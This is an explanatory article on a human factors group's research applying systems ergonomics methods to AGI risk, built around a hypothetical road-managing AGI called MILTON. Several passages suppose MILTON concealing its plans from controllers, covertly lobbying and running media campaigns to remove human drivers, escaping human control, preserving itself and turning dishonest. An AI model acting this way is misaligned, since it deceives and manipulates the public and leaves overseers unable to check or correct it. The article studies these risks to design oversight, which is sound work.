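# Systems ergonomics methods applied to the risks of artificial general intelligence

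## Human factors research and its turn to artificial general intelligence

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) is the discipline that studies how people, technology and organisations work together, and designs systems to fit them. Its subjects include the physical layout of a control room, the workload and decisions of a single operator, and the regulators, procedures and training of a whole industry. Its practitioners have long worked in fields where mistakes can kill people, such as air traffic control, military command and road transport. Since 2019, a group led by Paul Salmon, a professor at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, has also studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. The group writes a detailed description of such a system at work, for instance managing a road network, and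 then applies HFE methods to find out what could go wrong and what might prevent it.

### Systems in which nothing is broken

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) researchers treat a road network or a hospital as a sociotechnical system, meaning people, organisations, tools and rules that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. A safe drive to work depends on the driver and the car, but also on the engineers who timed the traffic lights, the police, the licensing authority, the people who write vehicle standards and the crew that mended the road.

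Systems of this kind have emergent properties, which arise from the way the parts interact and which no single part has. On a busy motorway, for example, one driver may brake lightly. The driver behind reacts a moment late and has to brake slightly harder, the next one harder again, and a few dozen cars back the traffic stops. No car has a fault, and every driver has behaved sensibly and legally. The jam comes from the gaps and delays between the cars. An emergent risk is a possible harm from the interaction of parts that are all working.

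This is why the group is dissatisfied with ordinary risk assessment. McLean, King and colleagues (2023) give the example of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, a study of an AGI that runs the roads of one Australian state. Engineers who use this method list the ways each component or process can fail, one at a time, and some have already applied it to future technologies. The method would miss the motorway jam, because no component failed. Formal assessments also tend to focus on what safety specialists call the sharp end, where a driver or pilot does the work, and leave out managers, regulators and designers.

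Component analysis is still useful, since brakes do fail. The claim is that it misses a class of risk, some of which can be caught by "systems HFE" methods, which model the structure and behaviour of a whole system. Researchers have applied these methods increasingly since the turn of the century. According to *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, the methods are meant to help analysts find leverage points, where a new intervention can have a significant effect on behaviour. An AGI in charge of a road network would exchange information with almost every other part of it, so the group expects many of the risks to lie in those exchanges. In *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, Salmon makes the same point about the AI agents now coming into use, writing that researchers have done little work on how they interact and that safety controls have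 to cover every interaction in the surrounding system as well as the AI itself.

### What the group means by AGI

In the road study, McLean and colleagues define AGI by contrast with "narrow" AI, which can do only one or a few specific tasks. An AGI would perform a wide range of cognitive tasks much as people do, and arguably better. It would learn, reason, use language and pursue complex goals in changing and uncertain surroundings. This is close to the usual definition, which METR's briefing *AGI* gives as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human capability on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR is an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

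The group does not use the term AGI quite consistently, though. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, a literature review by McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), first describes AGI as expected to exceed human intelligence in every aspect, then settles on any non-human agent with intelligence at or above human level. The difference matters for risk analysis because people could, at least in principle, supervise an AGI traffic manager about as able as a good human team, but supervising a system that outdoes them at everything is much harder. The reviewers also complain about terminology, and list seven terms that their sources use for machine intelligence at or above human level, including "strong AI" and "superintelligent agent".

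The "narrow" category also fits large language models less well than it fit the chess programs and driver-assistance systems of 2019. The road study already noted that GPT-4 could handle tasks in literature, medicine and coding. The group nonetheless treats AGI as hypothetical throughout. The review adopts the working assumption that AGI will be created, and the road study starts from the fact that it does not yet exist.

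### A warning in 2019

Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) gave an early statement of the programme in *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, a short article for general readers published that January. They attribute the danger to competence rather than malice, since a very capable system may find efficient ways to reach its goal that its makers would never have accepted. In one of their examples, an AGI given the job of preventing HIV decides to kill everybody who carries the virus. They add that many of the controls on human behaviour work through consciousness, emotions and moral values, and that an AGI could do harm without having any of these.

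They therefore called for three kinds of controls. The first would apply to designers and developers, so that they build safe systems. The second would be built into the AGI as decision rules, operating procedures, morals or "common sense". The third would be external to the AGI and include regulation, codes of practice and monitoring. HFE offered a procedure for finding the controls needed. Analysts would model a system's existing controls and how an AGI would be likely to behave under them, then look for safety risks. Where they found a gap, they would design a new control and run the model again to see whether the risk had gone.

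The results depend mostly on the second step, which is also the least certain. Nobody has observed an AGI, so the risks found with the model depend on what the analysts assume when they add one to it. In November of the same year, Salmon, Carden and Hancock brought the subject to their own profession with *Humanising non-human systems* (2019), at the annual conference of Australia's human factors society in Canberra.

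### What the literature on AGI risk contained

In the 2021 review, McLean and colleagues set out to find how much scientific work existed on these risks. On 26 August 2020 they searched three academic databases for English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals about the risks of AI at or above human level. The search returned 136 records, of which eleven remained after they removed duplicates and checked titles, abstracts and full texts. They found another five in the reference lists of eligible articles, and sorted the concerns raised in the sixteen articles into six categories.

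| Category of risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers | Failures of containment and control, during development or afterwards |
| Unsafe goals | Goals that people set badly, and goals that become unsafe as the AGI improves itself |
| Development of unsafe AGI | A race to be first that yields poor-quality systems and political tension |
| Poor ethics, morals and values | An AGI with no human morals, with the wrong ones, or without the capacity for moral judgement |
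| Inadequate management | Shortcomings of present risk-management and legal processes |
| Existential risks | Dangers to humanity as a whole |

The six categories differ in kind. A race between developers is a cause, an AGI escaping its owners' control is an event, and the end of humanity is an outcome that any of the other five might lead to. Some of the articles fall under several categories.

The reviewers' main complaint is that thirteen of the sixteen articles did not describe the capabilities, goals or tasks of a particular AGI. Of the other three, one surveyed public attitudes to AI in twelve occupations, in smart homes and in autonomous vehicles, and another modelled the spread of AI through manufacturing, communication and technology. The third concerned a malicious AGI, though it barely belongs in this group because malice is a motive and reveals little about the tasks a system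 carries out. The lack of description is a serious problem for HFE analysts because most formal risk assessment methods need at least a description of the tasks and goals, and more recent methods also need a description of the surrounding system. McLean and colleagues argue that nobody can accurately forecast the range of risks without this information.

They also found little formal analysis. Eight articles were philosophical discussions, two assessed existing standards and legal frameworks against AGI, one was the survey, and five used some kind of model. One of the five treated the race to build AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor bears its costs, win or lose. Barrett and Baum's 2017 article used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of earlier failures that could produce it. Of the sixteen articles, only theirs considered measures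 by society, restrictions placed on the AGI and the AGI's own design together. No article dealt with health care or defence, although a 2017 survey by Baum counted 45 active AGI projects, nine of them with military connections.

It is less clear how far this shows a gap in knowledge, because the search excluded conference papers, preprints and books, and the reviewers acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new work at conferences. Sixteen is therefore an undercount by an unknown margin, and the review cannot show whether formal work on AGI risk was scarce in 2020 or mostly appeared elsewhere. The point about specification is stronger because it does not depend on the total. A risk analyst cannot assess an AGI that an article does not describe, wherever the article was published.

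### Borrowing an AGI from fiction

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) dealt with the missing specification by using a fictional AGI, Prometheus, from *Life 3.0* by MIT professor Max Tegmark. In the story that opens the book, a small team secretly builds Prometheus and uses it to make money, then to gain influence through the media, and finally to dominate world politics. With Prometheus as their case, Salmon and colleagues identified fifteen categories of HFE method and considered what each could contribute to the design of such a system.

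They judged that every category had something to contribute, though certain methods would need extending first. They concluded that HFE "can and should" take part in AGI design and that the effort had to start at once. This is modest evidence, because three HFE researchers were assessing what their own discipline's methods could do in a fictional case, and the exercise gives no reason to think that any of the fifteen would have changed how the story ended. It did give the group a concrete system to reason about, which most of the articles in the review had lacked.

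### Ten researchers on what the discipline should do

By 2023 the concern had shifted from whether HFE could help to whether it was being used. *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023) reports little evidence that HFE was influencing AGI development programmes. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), a paper on AGI-controlled combat aircraft, had already made the same complaint. For the 2023 article, each of the ten authors separately answered three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which HFE concepts matter for it, and how HFE can help make it safe, ethical and usable. Salmon collated the answers, and the authors could make only minor corrections to one another's.

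The article's summary reports that the authors most often proposed to:

- collaborate with the developers of AGI;
- embed HFE in every stage of an AGI's life, from design to operation;
- spread HFE research in the disciplines that build AI, instead of keeping it in HFE journals and conferences.

The article adds to these the use of systems HFE methods to identify and manage risks. Some replies were more specific. Catherine Burns wanted HFE students to take courses in machine learning, philosophy and ethics. Missy Cummings asked for people with equal skill in human-systems engineering and AI. Neville Stanton proposed step-by-step introduction, with continual review and the ability to reverse a change if the risks were not under control. Most of this depends on the goodwill of developers who, according to the article, had a limited appreciation of what HFE does.

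Peter Hancock doubted that human-centred design would work at all for AGI. He argued that companies adopt it when it helps their profits and drop it as soon as it seems to threaten them, and that professional design standards take effect too slowly to matter at the speed of AGI development. Scott McLean pointed out that most human factors and ergonomics methods produce static pictures and take a long time to carry out, and that hierarchical methods may not fit future systems organised as networks. He wanted to combine existing methods with computer simulation. Gemma Read thought that many traditional concepts could become redundant, because an advanced AGI would probably design its own interfaces with people.

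The article's abstract describes broad agreement that AGI potentially poses an existential threat, but its summary of the replies lists an existential threat for six of the ten respondents. Nancy Cooke rejects the premise that AGI is possible and would rather see narrow systems that each do one thing reliably. Cummings is more concerned with people who trust today's AI too much, such as drivers who climb into the back seat because the car has steered itself well on an easy stretch of road. Six of the ten respondents also worked on the road study of the same year, so the article is better read as the position of one research group and some of its colleagues than as a survey of the profession.

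How long any of them have is also uncertain. The road study is set around 2050, based on estimates between 2040 and 2070 that McLean and colleagues cite from publications of 2011 and 2016. Forecasts in 2026 vary widely. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its list of questions on AGI (July 2026), showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong track records, using a demanding definition and conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If the earlier date is more accurate, Hancock's objection about slow standards becomes stronger, and an AGI traffic manager would have to work with roads much like today's.

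## What it means to model an AGI as one agent in a network

In the road study, McLean and colleagues imagine a government-owned AGI called MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network). It controls autonomous vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. An agent in the model is any person, organisation or machine that does tasks in the system. MILTON is one of 33 agents, and the others include drivers, cyclists, police, insurers, vehicle manufacturers, the federal road regulator, social media and phone apps.

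Putting an AGI on the same diagram as a cyclist and an insurance company changes where an analyst looks for risk. MILTON might cause a crash because it has a bad decision rule, or because a report of ice on a bridge never reached it. An analyst who examined only MILTON would find the bad rule but miss the lost report. The group's central premise is that risk lies in the relations between agents as well as inside the AGI.

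The road study applies this premise only in part. McLean and colleagues report that they included exchanges between MILTON and other agents but left out those among the other agents, such as between government and drivers. They acknowledge that further risks could emerge from the omitted exchanges.

### Three networks and how they combine

The group draws its diagrams with Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a framework also used to study air traffic control, submarine control rooms and darknet markets. EAST describes a system as three linked networks.

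| Network | Nodes | What a link means | Some nodes in the road study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Things the system has to do | One task follows, accompanies, influences or depends on the other | Road system monitoring; managing public relations |
| Social | Agents | The two agents communicate or exchange data | MILTON; police; cyclists; phone apps |
| Information | Pieces of information | The two pieces bear on each other | Traffic status; crash and injury data; AGI plans |

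Each network leaves out something important, so analysts combine them. The social network shows that MILTON communicates with people who drive partly automated cars, but not what they communicate about. The information network includes "traffic status" but does not show who needs it. When analysts lay the information network over the social one, "traffic status" becomes a label on the link from MILTON to those drivers, who need it to choose a route. When they lay it over the task network, the same label appears on the link from monitoring the roads to operating them. The result is a list of who must get what information from whom, and for which task. In broken-links analysis, analysts suppose that each transfer on this list fails and record the consequences.

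In earlier applications the analysts could watch the system at work. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, studied the operations room of a Royal Navy frigate in a shore-based simulator. An observer sat behind a crew member, listened to the radio traffic through the console, and recorded hand gestures and written notes. MILTON does not exist, so it could not be observed. Instead, six of the road study's researchers drew its networks over a two-day workshop, using published research, a model of the present Australian road system and their own experience. The links in the model are therefore ones that experienced road safety researchers think such a system would need.

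### Who holds which knowledge

"Situation awareness" is the human factors term for knowing what is going on around you. Mica Endsley, who wrote the most cited account of it, divides it into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. Distributed situation awareness is the view that this knowledge is spread over the agents of a system, with each agent holding the part it needs for its tasks.

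Stanton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fire crew. A handheld gas analyser senses a toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays the result. The firefighter carrying it reads the display, concludes that the building is dangerous and decides to leave. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, infers that the whole crew is at risk and changes to a defensive response. The commander never saw the reading, and nobody gave a verbal report. The crew still responded correctly to the gas, although no single agent had all the information.

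A team's knowledge can fit together in two ways. Agents have shared awareness when they understand the situation in the same way, and compatible awareness when each knows what its own task requires and these pieces of knowledge fit together. In *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, an article in the aviation magazine *HindSight*, Salmon argues that designers should aim for compatible awareness, because agents with different goals, tasks and experience see a situation differently even when they have the same information. Designers should therefore work out which agents need what information, when and in what format.

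A system can also be safer when its agents have different pictures of the situation. On the frigate, the officer of the watch keeps a lookout from the bridge and can overrule a manoeuvring order from the operations room if it looks dangerous. This check would be much less useful if the officer saw only what the operations room saw.

The two views differ less than they seem to. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs for military teams that include AI, quotes Endsley's definition of shared awareness, which covers only the requirements that team members have in common. On her account, too, a pilot and an army planner should mostly know different things. Stanton and colleagues, in turn, accept that awareness may overlap for brief periods. The disagreement is mainly about how much overlap a team needs, and it may need more in unfamiliar situations. Humr,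 Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, treat shared awareness as what allows a team to respond to something new, and regard autonomous systems' limited capacity for it as a complication.

### The case for showing controllers what the AGI knows

McLean and colleagues apply these ideas to the people who supervise MILTON. Their argument has four steps:

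1. Controllers can keep control of MILTON only if they notice a problem in time to act.
2. To notice it, they need to know the state of the roads and also what MILTON is doing, what it takes to be true and what it intends to do next.
3. MILTON's picture of the situation and its plans are inside MILTON.
4. MILTON must therefore present them to its controllers in a form they can use.

They use "explainable SA" (situation awareness) to mean an external representation of an AGI's awareness and cognition, including its data, simulations and plans. They regard it as a critical design requirement.

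Much simpler machines provide good evidence for the second step. Salmon describes a collision in which an automated vehicle had detected an obstacle in the road but did not inform its operator. *State-of-Science*, a review of three decades of theory by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, discusses the loss of Air France flight 447. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why it had done so or what control inputs would stabilise the aircraft. In both cases, people lacked information about the machine's state as well as about the world outside.

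The 2006 paper also proposes that one agent can compensate for a gap in another's awareness, which supports the third step. A firefighter who has not noticed the gas can learn of it from the analyser, a colleague or the commander. Similarly, controllers can learn most facts about roads from more than one source, since a driver, a camera or a police officer may report the same hazard. But only MILTON holds its plans, so if it does not pass them on, controllers cannot get them from another source.

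The first step is the weakest, because some controls work without anyone being aware of them. Traffic signal equipment that cannot show green in two conflicting directions prevents a certain kind of crash regardless of what MILTON intends or what its controllers know. Explainable SA is therefore one of several means of keeping control. It is also not enough by itself, because controllers who have seen a plan must still be able to judge it and have the power to stop it.

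Despite its name, explainable SA differs from most of what AI researchers call explainable AI. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a webinar summary, Endsley says that explainable AI mainly accounts for outputs after the fact and helps people build a general understanding of the system. Situation awareness depends more on displays of what a system is doing now and will do next. By her distinction, a display of MILTON's plans would count as transparency rather than explainability. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (2022) combines the two literatures, using human factors research to determine what information people need about an AI system's behaviour.

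Work on this continued in 2026 and now includes language models. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, derives ten requirements for AI decision support in safety-critical work from both Endsley's model and the distributed view, so a designer may not have to choose between them. A preprint, *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, applies distributed awareness to AGI and proposes "Ecological Alignment Interfaces", displays that would show people the boundary of safe operation when they cannot see how the AGI is pursuing its goals. Both papers offer proposals, and McLean and colleagues likewise present explainable SA as a new research direction without giving a design for the display.

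### A correct picture of the traffic and no picture of the plan

MILTON could conclude from accurate crash data that people drive worse than machines, and set out to remove human drivers from the roads. McLean and colleagues suggest it could do this by running social media campaigns about the poor safety of older cars, lobbying governments, influencing insurers to raise premiums, or making the roads harder for people to drive on.

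The controllers' screens, meanwhile, show traffic flow, road conditions and crash counts accurately. MILTON and its controllers agree on all of these, so their awareness of the traffic is shared as well as compatible. As some people give up driving, crashes fall, and the controllers will probably read this as a success. They would discover the policy only after it had largely worked, and no elected official would have approved it.

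The road study lists this kind of failure among its risks. If MILTON does not transfer its plans to the controllers, they cannot check those plans against what they programmed or maintain an appropriate level of control. The case is not evidence for the distributed view over Endsley's, because the failure also fits her model. In her terms, the controllers perceive and comprehend the traffic but cannot project its future, which now depends on MILTON's plans.

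The network shows where else a controller might look for signs of MILTON's plan. The plan is internal, but carrying it out leaves traces with other agents. An insurer has received unusual risk figures, a minister's office has received a proposal, and an app company has seen a campaign. If these agents reported to the controllers, the controllers might reconstruct the plan without relying on a display that MILTON fills in, where it might conceal its intentions. But the road study left out exchanges between agents other than MILTON, such as reports from insurers to controllers.

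### When one agent understands far more

Compatible awareness exists because agents know different things, so a difference in knowledge does not rule it out. For example, a firefighter cannot smell every toxic gas but can rely on an analyser without understanding how it detects them. This works because the analyser's job is simple, its output is a number with a plain meaning, and people can test it against a known sample of gas.

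Stanton and colleagues suggest that the agents in the fire example may represent different stages of awareness: the analyser perceives, the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects. The instrument supplies a reading, and people work out what it means and what will happen next. An AGI such as MILTON fits this pattern poorly because it would do all three, probably better than its controllers. The controllers would then have to assess another agent's understanding and forecasts, which is much harder than acting on a reading.

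McLean and colleagues raise two difficulties relevant to explainable SA, although they do not combine them into an objection to it. A superior intelligence may understand connections between pieces of information that human analysts cannot. MILTON might also handle its 37 sub-tasks by merging some of them into composites that make no sense to the people working with it. In either case, MILTON could display its entire plan honestly without its controllers understanding it.

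A simplified display would help, and simplifying need not reduce understanding. According to the *State-of-Science* review, better mental representations of a situation tend to be more economical. Expert chess players, for example, see groups of pieces instead of single ones. But experts learn from long experience of similar cases what they can safely ignore. Nobody would have that experience with MILTON at first, and MILTON might be the only agent able to produce the simplified display.

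Speed also limits human control. According to the National Academies report, when an AI operates too fast, or with too much data, for people to manage by hand, they cannot be expected to catch errors before they happen. They may still be able to turn the system off or change its behavior in a slower, outer loop of control.

Whether compatible awareness is possible therefore depends on the question the controllers have to answer. If the display showed road closures, they could probably check whether a plan would close the only road to a hospital, whatever MILTON's reasons for it. They could not reliably judge whether the plan was the best available, or what it would do to the state's towns over ten years. With an AGI whose abilities far exceed its controllers', explainable SA could at most help them check its plans against limits people had set in advance.

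### Whether a machine can be aware

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) rejects the idea of awareness in a machine or a system, arguing that inanimate objects are not aware of anything. In her view, displays, reports and computers are sources of situation awareness, and Salmon and his colleagues confuse these sources with awareness itself. Information that a decision maker has not taken in is, by definition, not situation awareness. The objection is partly about what researchers should study. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* contrasts a psychological approach, which places awareness only in people's minds, with an engineering approach, which places it in objects, and a systems approach, which places it in the interaction between people and objects.

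The 2006 paper suggests a reply, since it attributes awareness to technology "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually relevant information". EAST requires awareness only in this sense. A gas analyser can be a node because it holds a reading and passes it on, and the analysis would be the same if "awareness" were replaced everywhere by "information held". The National Academies report similarly limits AI "self-awareness" to a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, without implying consciousness.

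Endsley also allows that awareness could be in an artefact if the artefact were itself a cognizant and independent decision maker. This condition excludes gas analysers and cockpit displays, but it comes close to describing an AGI. Her objection is therefore weakest for an AGI, unless "cognizant" requires conscious experience. In that case, the disagreement is about consciousness and has little effect on the risk analysis.

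Endsley makes another point in the same article that is harder to answer. She argues that if awareness is a property of the system, it is enough for the needed awareness to be somewhere in the system. In the road case, the system would then have been fully aware of the plan to remove human drivers, because MILTON was. Defenders of the distributed view can reply that compatible awareness requires each agent to have the awareness its own task needs, which the controllers lacked. That reply is sound, but it comes very close to Endsley's definition of team awareness, the degree to which every member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. Both sides would then ask whether MILTON's controllers had the awareness they needed for their task.

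### Risk in the goals and risk in the links

Much of the literature on AGI risk attributes the danger to the system's goals. McLean and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent will develop certain sub-goals to achieve its main objective. These could include acquiring resources, preventing its own deactivation and improving itself. On this view, the network around an AGI is secondary, because the AGI's goals will determine how it uses the network, what it conceals and which new links it tries to create.

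The most persuasive argument for this view is that good communication can make a bad goal more dangerous. More complete medical records would only help the AGI in the group's 2019 article find the HIV carriers it kills. In a milder case from the road study, good information could lead MILTON to recommend eliminating the road system. McLean and colleagues expect that MILTON will probably make this recommendation as it learns and comes to see the system as dangerous, expensive and polluting.

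The network view is most useful when an AGI's goals are harmless. An AGI that aims to prevent crashes will still cause them if hazard reports do not arrive, and studying its goals would not reveal this. The effect of any goal also depends on what the AGI can reach. In the road study, MILTON will probably have no direct connection with cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, and would have to influence them through apps and the media. An identical AGI without those channels could do less harm, so people can reduce the risk by limiting an AGI's connections even if they cannot yet specify its goals properly. Salmon's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Situation Awareness* (2008), opens with a quotation that makes the point more generally: cognitive science normally studies the individual agent, but in many human endeavours something more than the individual determines the outcome.

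The two views are compatible, since an AGI can have both a bad goal and bad connections. But the network method treats problems with goals as problems with communication. In the road study, MILTON's objective functions are information that passes from the task of managing the AGI to the task of operating it. The risk on that link is that the objectives do not arrive, in which case MILTON may pursue its own goals and leave human control. This does not cover an objective that arrives intact but was badly chosen.

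## Breaking the links between agents: the road traffic study

The risks listed in the road study, including the one in which MILTON never receives its objectives, come from broken-links analysis (EAST-BL). The procedure dates from 2017, and its developers first applied it to a naval training exercise.

### Accidents as missing information

In 2017, Stanton and Harvey's *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* offered broken-links analysis as an alternative to methods that predict human error by sorting mistakes into types and applying the types to one task or device at a time. Their analysis instead assumes that most, if not all, accidents and near misses result at least partly from a failure to pass information between agents or tasks. In 1987, for example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left harbour with its bow doors open and capsized, because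 nobody had told the bridge crew they were open. At Kegworth in 1989, the pilots of a burning airliner shut down the wrong engine because the instruments had not made clear which one was on fire.

The words "at least partly" make this premise hard to refute. For almost any accident, an investigator can name a fact that would have prevented it if the right person had known it in time. Even when a brake fails without warning, the investigator can describe the failure as a missing inspection report. This is a weakness in a theory of accidents, but it matters less in a search procedure, which only has to prompt analysts to ask useful questions.

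In the exercise, Hawk jets imitated sea-skimming missiles so that frigate crews could practise detecting them. The lecture slides *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)* (Stanton, 2023) attribute the training to the 1982 Exocet missile strike on HMS Sheffield. The crew detected the missile too late to react, and twenty of them died. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, so its pilots judged their height by looking at the waves. The Navy raised the minimum height after a jet struck the sea in 2000, and again when less experienced pilots joined the programme.

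Stanton and Harvey interviewed an expert on these flights twice and drew the networks, which the expert then checked. The networks contained seven agents with 19 links between them, ten tasks with 12 links, and 25 pieces of information. They identified 137 risks by breaking these 31 links. In one, the duty holder (the person accountable for the risk to life) does not tell the pilots where the boundaries of flight operations lie, so they do not know which risks to report. The proposed remedy is to make the boundaries clear to them. Most of the other remedies in the published extract also just state the opposite of the failure.

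Comparing rows was more informative. Flying higher makes the pilot safer, but a Hawk at that height no longer resembles a sea-skimming missile, so the frigate's crew trains less realistically and is in more danger if a real one comes. Stanton and Harvey already mention this transfer of risk in their account of the background, so their analysis may have illustrated the trade-off more than revealed it, although they present it as a discovery.

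### The procedure on a network of four agents

The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the task, social and information networks.
2. For each link between two tasks or two agents, list the pieces of information that should pass along it.
3. Suppose that one piece does not arrive on one link, and write down what goes wrong.
4. Repeat this for every piece on every link.
5. Propose a measure against each risk.

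Analysts do not break the links of the information network because, Stanton and Harvey argue, information fails only when an agent or task fails to use it or pass it on.

A small invented network shows how this works. Its four agents are an AGI that manages traffic (A), its human controllers (C), automated vehicles (V) and road users such as cyclists and pedestrians (U). The AGI exchanges information with the controllers and the vehicles. The vehicles also signal to road users, who send nothing back.

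| Link | Information that should pass along it |
|---|---|
| A to C | Traffic status; the AGI's plans |
| C to A | Objectives; commands |
| A to V | Routes; hazard warnings |
| V to A | Position; road conditions |
| V to U | Whether the vehicle is about to stop |

The five links carry nine items, so the analyst has nine failures to consider. In the first, road conditions do not pass from the vehicles to the AGI. A vehicle skids on an icy bridge and records the ice, but the report is lost. The AGI does not know about the ice, so it keeps sending vehicles over the bridge without warning them, and the controllers' screens show an open road. The analyst enters this as one row, with the vehicles as sender, the AGI as receiver, road conditions as the missing item and crashes on ice as the result.

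A different problem arises if that link is restored but the AGI's plans do not pass from A to C. To relieve a motorway, the AGI might decide to send lorries through a small town at night. Its data are correct and the traffic flows well, but the controllers, who would have refused, learn of the decision only when the lorries appear on their screens. The row in the analyst's table has the same form as in the ice case, where the AGI lacked a fact, but here the people lack a chance to object.

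Analysts also calculate several measures of how well connected the networks are:

- **Density** is the number of links divided by the number possible. Each of the four agents could send to three others, so twelve one-way links are possible and the density is 5/12, or 0.42.
- **Out-degree** is the share of the other agents that an agent sends to, and **in-degree** is the share it receives from.
- **Closeness** is the number of other agents divided by the total number of steps needed to reach them. The AGI reaches C and V in one step each and U in two, so its closeness is 3/4, or 0.75.
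- **Betweenness** is the share of pairs of other agents whose shortest route runs through the agent in question. Leaving out the AGI, there are six ordered pairs. The routes from C to V, from C to U and from V to C all run through the AGI. V reaches U directly, and U cannot send to anyone. The AGI's betweenness is therefore 3/6, or 0.5. (Where a pair has several equally short routes, each counts as a fraction.)

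| Agent | Out-degree | In-degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Controllers | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vehicles | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Road users | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

High betweenness shows where a failure can spread. The report of ice could reach the controllers only through the AGI, so when the AGI missed it, the controllers did too. If the vehicles also reported directly to the controllers, the AGI's betweenness would fall to 2/6 and the controllers could notice that the AGI was sending traffic onto ice.

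The procedure breaks one transfer at a time and assumes everything else works. Many real accidents need several failures at once, which Stanton and Harvey left to future work. In 2023, Stanton still listed multiple failures as a possible development, along with models that change over time and the transfer of wrong information as well as missing information.

### How eight researchers built MILTON

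The road study's eight authors first had to invent the system that they would then break. They assumed that MILTON would be an early version and that fully automated vehicles would still share the roads with partly automated and ordinary ones. They gave it four goals:

- safety, meaning fewer crashes, injuries and deaths, and also better road user behaviour and safer vehicles;
- efficiency, meaning less congestion, shorter journeys and better freight movement;
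- environmental protection, including lower emissions;
- economy, meaning a cheaper transport system that supports growth.

At the first of three online workshops, they discussed which functions of the present road system an AGI could take over. At the other two, they used work domain analysis, which describes a system at five levels, from its purposes down to its physical objects, to map MILTON and its surroundings. They also considered privacy, human rights, fairness and whether the public would trust the system.

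For present-day roads, the study drew on an existing model from Read and McLean's *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system*. The model maps who controls the introduction of new technologies on Australian roads and what feedback they get. Read and McLean had found gaps in the controls, such as legislation, and in the feedback, such as monitoring of how people change their behaviour in response to new technologies.

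Six of the authors drew the networks, and the other two, Neville Stanton and Chris Baber, reviewed the drafts. The six then checked the revised versions separately until they agreed. Four people worked out which information should pass along each link. Scott McLean broke the links alone, and Paul Salmon reviewed the result. Brandon King sorted the risks into categories, and McLean checked the sorting. McLean and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks.

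| Network | Nodes | Links | Density | Key nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | AGI system operations; public relations |
| Social | 33 | 546 | 0.51 | Personal apps; police; social media |
| Information | 41 | 433 | 0.27 | AGI behaviour; incidents; objective functions; road user behaviour; options generated by MILTON |

A key node is one that scores more than one standard deviation above the network's average on the measures.

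The five tasks are operating the roads, monitoring them, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. Together they contain 37 sub-tasks. The researchers used broad main tasks to keep the analysis manageable. That helps to explain the high density, because almost any two tasks this broad influence or depend on each other.

McLean and colleagues infer from the density that the tasks are tightly coupled, so poor monitoring would quickly lead to poor operation. Humans monitor only one of the five tasks, managing the AGI. It is also the least connected task, sending information to two of the other four and receiving it from two. Operating the AGI exchanges information in both directions with all four of the others.

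### The 363 risks

Breaking the links between tasks gave 141 risks, and breaking those between agents gave 222.

| Category | From tasks | From agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON removes itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
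| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation of MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Number of risks** | **141** | **222** | **363** |

The category counts add up to 488 because one risk can belong to several categories. Without the status of the vehicles connected to it, for instance, MILTON cannot control them safely or efficiently. McLean and colleagues write that more than 80% of the risks concern safety and efficiency, but they do not report how many risks are in both categories. The figure can be right only if that number is 24 or fewer.

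Most of the published rows describe ordinary losses that would be just as plausible if a database, rather than MILTON, held the data. For example, MILTON does not pass crash and injury data to vehicle manufacturers, so they fail to improve occupant protection. It also does not pass the data to the state government, which then misses new kinds of crash, such as collisions between automated vehicles, and leaves its policy unchanged.

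The rows on human control depend more on what MILTON is. All five published examples from the social network concern transfers from MILTON to its controllers: its explanations, behaviour, plans, awareness, and "imagination" (its simulations of different courses of action). If MILTON does not explain its decisions, the controllers may mistrust it and fail to use its ability to make radical improvements. The same row also lists the risk that MILTON may begin to be dishonest with them. The first outcome would waste a useful system, while the second would make it dangerous, and the row gives no reason why a missing explanation would lead to dishonesty.

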